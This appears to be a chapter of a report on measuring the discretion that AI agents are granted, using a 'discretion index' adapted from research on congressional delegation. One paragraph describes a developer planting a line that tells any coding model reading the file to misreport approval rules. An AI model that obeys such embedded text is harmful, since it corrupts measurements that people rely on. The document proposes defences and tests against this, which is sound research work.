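Another proposal, from Cihon and others in 2025, is to score an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code. Code is good evidence on some questions, such as whether the software pauses for a human before making a payment, and an inspector can check this without running the agent.

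Agents with the same code and the same autonomy level can still differ widely in discretion. The two refund agents at Level 4 could run on identical software with different prompts, but one set the shop's refund policy (discretion index 0.32) and the other only applied it (0.10). A code inspection would give them the same score. The discretion index therefore has to be scored from the text of the instructions, and code inspection is most useful for checking which of the limits in that text are enforced.

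### A protocol for configurations

The work on laws suggests a procedure for coding configurations with a language model. Nobody has tested it on agents.

1. Collect every text and setting that reaches the agent, and record who wrote each one and when.
2. Split the text into provisions, with one rule or grant in each, and set aside descriptions.
3. Have a language model label each provision. It can delegate, constrain, do both, settle a choice or be unclear. For a constraint, the model also names the kind. It must quote the words that support each label.
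4. Merge duplicates and resolve conflicts between layers.
5. Have two people code a sample independently, without seeing the model's labels.
6. Publish precision and recall for every category alongside the scores.

With the quotations from the third step, ordinary software can check that the words appear in the file, and a person can review a label in seconds.

Conflicts between layers need a written rule, or the coding model will resolve them by its own default. Suppose a shop's system prompt caps refunds at $200, a branch's instruction file allows $500 for regular customers, and the payment system rejects anything above $300. If the branch has authority to raise the cap, the limit for regular customers is the payment system's $300. If it doesn't, the limit is $200. If nobody has specified whether it does, the coder should record the conflict as unclear instead of choosing the stricter figure,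 since the agent will also have to choose.

Informal wording causes trouble because the same words can do different jobs. Vannoni and colleagues could assume that "can" in a statute grants permission, but a coder of agent instructions can't. These lines are invented:

| Line | Label |
|---|---|
| "You can refund up to $50 without asking me." | Delegates, with a spending limit and an approval rule above it |
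| "Can you check the order history first?" | Constrains: a set procedure |
| "Refunds can take five days to arrive." | Description |
| "Maybe run the big ones past Dana." | Unclear: advice or a duty to consult |
| "Don't go mad with vouchers." | Delegates: the agent decides how many is too many |

The last line sounds like a spending limit, but Epstein and O'Halloran's category covers only limits that give a sum or a formula. The codebook should include examples like these because sensible people could easily label them differently.

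Some instructions are inside code. A settings file has a fixed format, so a short program can list its entries more reliably than a language model can. But a refund tool might reject any amount above a value called REFUND_LIMIT, which the coder has to find in a different file. If the system prompt states the same cap, the two count as one provision. A programmer's comment such as "ask Priya before changing this function" is also a provision if the agent will read it, even though no software enforces it, but a command that only illustrates how a tool works is not a provision.

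### When the coder is a language model too

A language model that codes a configuration reads instructions written for a language model, and it may follow them instead of coding them. A file that requires answers in French might get French labels, which is harmless. But a developer who wanted a low discretion score could add a line telling any model that reads the file to report an approval rule for every action. The coding model should therefore have no tools and should receive the configuration marked as material to label. Researchers can test these precautions by adding such lines to files they have already coded and checking that the other labels stay the same.

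If the same model runs the agent and codes its instructions, it will probably make the same mistake on an ambiguous line both times, so its labels may match the agent's behaviour but not what the principal wrote. Researchers can solve this by also coding the instructions with a model from another developer and comparing both models' labels with the human coders' labels. Where the human coders label a line an order and the agent's own model labels it a choice, the agent is likely to exercise discretion that the principal did not mean to give it.

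### Reporting the errors

Even a low error rate can distort the discretion index badly, because a kind of constraint counts as present if the coding model finds it even once. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding any given kind of constraint in any given provision. The refund agent has five of the fourteen kinds, which leaves nine for the model to find by mistake. This table shows the average effect if the configuration grew but kept the same delegation ratio and the same five kinds, so that the true score stayed at 0.26. It assumes that the errors are independent.

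| Provisions | Kinds found by mistake | Total kinds found | Discretion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 10.7 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 0.00 |

Even if the model got about 99 per cent of these labels right, the longest configuration would still appear to leave its agent no discretion. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's method also counts a constraint as present after a single flag, so it is prone to the same error on long laws.

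A person can remove most false findings with little work by reading the quoted passages for each kind of constraint in each file, stopping at the first genuine one. For many files, this means reading about a dozen short passages. Finding the constraints that the model missed still requires hand coding the text it did not flag.

The hand-coded sample has to contain enough examples of each rare kind of provision. If one provision in 200 has an expiry date, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five. A model that found four of the five would have a measured recall of 80 per cent, but its true recall could plausibly be from 28 to over 99 per cent. If it found 40 of 50, the range would narrow to 66 to 90 per cent. Researchers can get more examples by oversampling files likely to contain expiry dates, such as those for payment agents, and then weighting the results to match the full collection.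 They should also exclude from the test any provisions they used to write the codebook and prompt.

Error rates may also go out of date. Franchino and colleagues suggest that software trained on hand-coded provisions may have trouble with newer laws, and the way developers write instructions for agents is probably changing faster than the way legislators write laws. Each new batch of configurations and each new version of the coding model therefore needs a fresh hand-coded sample.

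Known error rates can correct a total. If the software flags 500 approval rules with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, the best estimate of the real number is

$$500 \times \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 800$$

About 400 of the flagged rules are genuine, and the software missed another 400 in the files it read. The correction can't identify which files contain the missed rules, so it improves an estimate for many agents together but not the score of any one agent.

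## From single agents to a yearly figure for society

A yearly figure for society would cover many agents together. Epstein and O'Halloran produced a similar figure for laws by averaging the discretion index over each year's major laws from 1947 to the early 1990s. The average was higher in the 1960s, when the Great Society programmes expanded the federal government, and lower in the gridlocked 1980s. The delegation ratio stayed roughly constant over the period, while constraints increased. Their explanation is that a fixed number of legislators had more government to oversee, so they enlisted interest groups, the courts and other officials to help.

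They also suggest that scholars' views changed with the level of delegation. In the late 1960s, Theodore Lowi feared that delegation would keep growing, while scholars in the late 1980s wrote about how carefully Congress limited it. Anyone starting a series on AI agents now would have even fewer years of evidence than Lowi did.

Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that fears of Congress abdicating its role are misplaced. The yearly average is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures discretion per law. They say government activity was widening, so agencies could have gained authority overall even if the typical new law gave them less. The average also leaves out older laws still in force. In 1985, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency was still using powers Congress had granted in 1970.

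The sample is small too, at 257 laws over 46 years, or five to six a year. If five laws in a year score the overall average of 0.18 and a sixth scores 1.00, the yearly figure rises to 0.32. Some of the trend may also come from changes in the subjects Congress legislated on. Seven of the twelve highest-scoring laws date from the 1960s, and most of those seven concern health or clean air, where Congress usually delegates a lot.

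Each law also counts equally, whether it has one major provision or 674. The average delegation ratio per law is 28.4 per cent, but when all the provisions are pooled, 25.6 per cent of them delegate. The gap is modest for laws but could be much larger for AI agents, because a few configurations may carry out most of the tasks.

### What to count

A yearly series for AI could average over agents, configurations, tasks or decisions. Agents are hard to count because one product can start a thousand copies of itself within hours. Configurations are easier to count, but heavily used ones should count for more than abandoned ones. Researchers could score the configurations in use on a fixed date each year and weight each one by the number of tasks it handled.

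Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the unit measured. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found a share of 69 per cent in a survey of executives in four countries. The samples and questions differ, so the two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. But more than two-thirds of those executives regularly used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so the number of users is a poor guide to the amount of work done with AI.

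The wording of a question also has to stay the same. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9 per cent of firms used AI in mid-2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 per cent between December and May, and some of that increase presumably comes from the broader question. A discretion index would have the same problem whenever researchers revised their list of constraints. They could solve it by scoring one year's configurations with both the old and new lists.

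### Sampling configurations that are private

Public files are the easiest to collect, but they come from an unusual group. Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million skill files from 195,841 accounts, an average of about 19 each, and most of the contributors were technically sophisticated early adopters.

A statistical office could instead draw a random sample of organisations, as it does for other business surveys, and promise confidentiality. Each organisation could run the coding software on its own computers and send back only the labels and the number of tasks, so the office wouldn't need to see the prompts. Inspectors could check a few organisations by hand. Some organisations would refuse to take part, and those with the loosest settings might be the most reluctant.

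Developers could provide figures sooner because they already process their customers' system prompts. But each developer sees only its own customers, so a company that switched from one developer's model to another's would show up as a fall in the first developer's figures and a rise in the second's. Regulators might also judge developers on the figures they report.

### Choosing the weights

These three agents are invented, and their discretion scores are fixed.

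| Agent | Discretion index | Decisions a month | Money involved | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.50 | 90,000 | $0 | 10 |
| Refund agent | 0.26 | 9,000 | $300,000 | 9,000 |
| Loan agent | 0.10 | 1,000 | $9,700,000 | 1,000 |

The average depends almost entirely on the weights:

| Weighted by | Average discretion |
|---|---|
| Nothing (each agent counts once) | 0.29 |
| Decisions | 0.47 |
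| Decisions, with refunds and loans counting three times because nobody can undo them | 0.44 |
| People affected | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.10 |

None of these weights is the correct one. Money is a sensible weight for someone worried about financial losses, but it gives the coding agent no weight, even if that agent could delete the company's records. Weighting by decisions counts an agent's freedom twice, once in the score and again in the weight, because an agent with more freedom makes more decisions itself. The number of tasks is a safer main weight because the principal largely determines it, although tasks vary in size. Researchers should choose the main weight before seeing any results and publish the figures from the other weights beside the main one.

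AI companies often measure use by the number of tokens their models produce, which gives heavy users more weight in an average. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex accounts for more than 85 per cent of the average OpenAI worker's output tokens, but 99.8 per cent of all tokens generated inside the company. The company-wide share is higher because Codex users produce far more text than other workers. Tokens would be a bad weight for discretion, since a model that used twice as many words to make the same decision would count double.

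### Agents that instruct other agents

Suppose a manager tells an agent to run a marketing campaign as it thinks best, and the agent's configuration scores 0.60. The agent then creates nine sub-agents and gives them narrow instructions that score 0.05 each. The average over the ten agents is about 0.11, which wrongly suggests that discretion has fallen sharply. The manager has made no further decisions, and the first agent used its own discretion to choose the sub-agents' instructions.

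A yearly series should therefore treat the whole chain as one grant from the person at the top. It should count the constraints a human wrote for the sub-agents and any human limit on how many the agent may create, but not the rules one agent writes for another. Similarly, the statutory index scores what Congress gives the executive branch, not how a department divides the work among its staff.

When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, neither instructs the other. They belong to two chains with different principals, and each chain should count separately.

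### When discretion falls in every field and rises overall

This example is constructed. Agents do two kinds of work, and principals reduce the discretion they grant in both:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean discretion in office tasks | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mean discretion in coding | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Office tasks as a share of the work | 80% | 40% |
| Coding as a share of the work | 20% | 60% |
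| Overall mean | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The overall mean rises by 0.08 because work has shifted towards coding, where agents have more freedom. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To report the two effects separately, let $s_i$ be field $i$'s share of the work and $d_i$ its mean discretion. A bar marks the average of the two years, and $\Delta$ marks the change between them. Then

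$$\Delta D = \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta d_i + \sum_i \bar{d}_i\,\Delta s_i$$

The first sum is the change within fields:

$$0.6 \times (-0.02) + 0.4 \times (-0.05) = -0.032$$

The second is the effect of the changing mix:

$$0.19 \times (-0.4) + 0.475 \times 0.4 = +0.114$$

Together they add up to 0.082, the full rise. Publishing a second series that keeps the first year's shares fixed would be simpler for general readers. In that series, mean discretion falls from 0.26 to 0.23.

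Both results are true. The fixed-share series better shows whether principals have become more permissive about the same work, while the overall mean better shows how much freedom agents now have on the average task. The fixed-share series can still mislead if the fields are too broad. For example, coding might include both small repairs and whole new programs, and a shift from one to the other would look like a change in how permissive principals were. Researchers should use the narrowest fields that still contain enough agents.

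The mix of users is already changing quickly. According to OpenAI, the number of Codex users who weren't developers rose 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and mid-2026, though much of this must reflect a tiny starting point. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers made up about 20 per cent of users and were growing in number more than three times as fast as developers. If office agents have less discretion than coding agents, as in the example, this shift would lower the overall mean and could hide a rise in discretion in both fields.

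A mean also leaves out the work that people haven't given to agents. Suppose agents do 5 per cent of a country's work in one year, with mean discretion of 0.26, and 10 per cent the next year, with mean discretion of 0.20. If work done by people counts as zero, discretion per unit of all work rises from 0.013 to 0.020, although the agents' mean falls. Anyone concerned about society as a whole needs this figure too, for the same reason that Epstein and O'Halloran's average couldn't show whether agencies had gained power overall.

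### The nearest existing figures

The Agent Delegability Index, published in October 2026 in *The Delegation Divide*, comes closest to a world total. Two Claude models rated 18,796 occupational tasks on its four-level scale. At level 2, an agent can do substantial parts of a task, but a person must do at least one essential step or check the work. At level 3, a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. When the ratings are weighted by employment in 146 countries, tasks at level 2 or above account for 35.2 per cent of working time, and tasks at level 3 account for 2.5 per cent.

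The 35.2 per cent figure includes the whole of each level 2 task, even the part a person would still have to do. It falls to 29.5 per cent if we count only the share of each task that an agent could take over. Both figures measure how much could be delegated to agents, not how much authority they have been granted, so an employer that banned agents completely wouldn't lower them.

The index also depends heavily on which model does the rating. Claude Sonnet's ratings give 35.3 per cent and Claude Haiku's give 51.4 per cent. Describing the rater in the prompt as a coding agent with tools made little difference to Haiku's ratings, but it raised the share of a 1,500-task sample that Sonnet put at level 2 or above from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent. If researchers changed the prompt between yearly editions, they could create a larger rise in the index than any real one.

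High-income countries score 48.7 per cent and low-income countries 22.5 per cent. Each occupation has the same ratings in every country, so the gap comes almost entirely from differences in the jobs people do. A country whose farm workers moved into offices would score higher even if AI stayed the same.

Official surveys measure the use of AI but rarely the authority given to it. The British government survey *AI Adoption Research* comes closer than most. In it, 84 per cent of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its output. That could mean a manager approves every decision or glances at a sample once a month. The second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on interviews with 3,503 businesses and covers human oversight again, so Britain may soon have the start of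 a series.

Businesses may not know the answers. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. Businesses might find it easier to answer a question about whether any AI agent may take particular actions without approval, such as paying a supplier or rejecting a job applicant.

Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, asked more than 1,300 executives a similar question. Only 10 per cent of organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian trade press report. This figure comes closest of these to measuring grants of authority, but the evidence is weak. The company sells AI services, and the figure excludes organisations that gave an agent complete control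 of only one function.

AI companies publish more frequent figures. TechRadar's *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* reports that agents produced 55 per cent of the output tokens of OpenAI's business customers in the European Union by the end of September 2026, and notes that this is a share of tokens, not of companies. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe despite 8-fold surge* (2026) gives national figures from 22 per cent in Slovenia to 85 per cent in Lithuania. This gap does not mean that Lithuanian companies trust their agents four times as much, because a few heavy users could account for much of the difference in a small country, and an agent that needs approval for every step still produces tokens.

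Anthropic's records on automatic approval and on the share of research that Claude leads come closer to measuring exercised discretion, but they cover only one company's products and staff. The Agentic Adoption Index covers more occupations but leaves out the instructions that limit an agent. Reweighting these figures would not produce a discretion index, because none of them records what the principal left the agent to decide.

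### Does more discretion mean less human influence?

If a good yearly measure of AI agents' discretion rose steadily for ten years, that would not by itself show that humans were losing influence, because a principal can give up decisions and still get the results she wants. Epstein and O'Halloran make this argument about airline safety. If the regulator shares the legislators' aims, broad discretion produces roughly what they would have chosen. Legislators who know less than the regulator could write a detailed formula that forces it to carry out a policy neither side wants.

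The argument depends on shared aims and visible failures. Airlines have both, and a crash is impossible to miss. A coding agent whose work must pass a thorough set of tests is fairly similar. An agent that screens job applicants is different, because the employer never meets the people the agent rejects and may not find out for years that some of them were good. The same rise in discretion would be much more worrying in recruitment than in thoroughly tested coding, which is another reason to publish the series by field.

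Epstein and O'Halloran also regard delegation as self-regulating, since Congress can adjust it when circumstances change. In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues deny that this will stay true of AI. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work may no longer know what instructions to give the agent, even though it can still change them.

A fall in the yearly figure wouldn't be reassuring by itself either, because very few people can be the ones giving the narrow instructions. Epstein and O'Halloran warn that if Congress kept all the important decisions, powerful committee leaders would make them, and ordinary members would be little better off than if Congress had handed everything to the agencies.

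Here is a constructed version for AI agents. A thousand shops of equal size each write their own rules for a refund agent, with mean discretion of 0.30. Then 600 of them switch to a strict template from one software company, which scores 0.10. Mean discretion falls to 0.18. To measure how concentrated the rule-writing is, let $w_j$ be the share of tasks governed by author $j$'s rules. The effective number of authors is

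$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Economists use the same formula to measure market concentration. It gives 1,000 before the switch and 2.8 after. The agents have less discretion, but the shopkeepers have less influence too, because a few employees of the software company now write the refund policy for most of the customers.

The 2.8 would exaggerate the loss if the shops had compared several templates and could easily edit the one they chose, but it would be about right if they had accepted the default without reading it. Researchers would therefore need to record who wrote each provision, who can change it, and whether anyone has.

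Broad discretion can also spread influence. A residents' association that can't afford a planning lawyer might let an agent decide which documents to read and which objections to raise against a new road. Its agent would score high on the index, and the association would have more say than before.

The limited evidence suggests that the principals aren't a cross-section of society. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 52 per cent of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 20 per cent of all firms with ten or more employees, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Generative AI reached 68 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 but only 14 per cent of those aged 55 to 74, and 43 per cent of the older group saw no need for AI. Older people who have never used an AI agent may still have to deal with someone else's,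 such as a landlord's.

Use is also unevenly spread among adopters. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex accounts for 63 per cent of output tokens at organisations outside OpenAI, though only about 17 per cent of their active users used it. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the top tenth of firms by AI usage produce 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* explains that the top tenth is chosen afresh each month, so the same firms may not be pulling further ahead. About 65 per cent of firms in the top tenth are in North America.

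These figures describe who uses AI and how much text it produces for them. To connect a discretion series with human influence, researchers would have to link each configuration to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's owner, so that fifty subsidiaries following one head office's rules are not counted as fifty independent principals. They would also need to know how many people the agent's decisions affect and whether those people can appeal. In the refund example, customers had no say in the rules even when a thousand shopkeepers wrote them, and a measure covering only principals would not record this.
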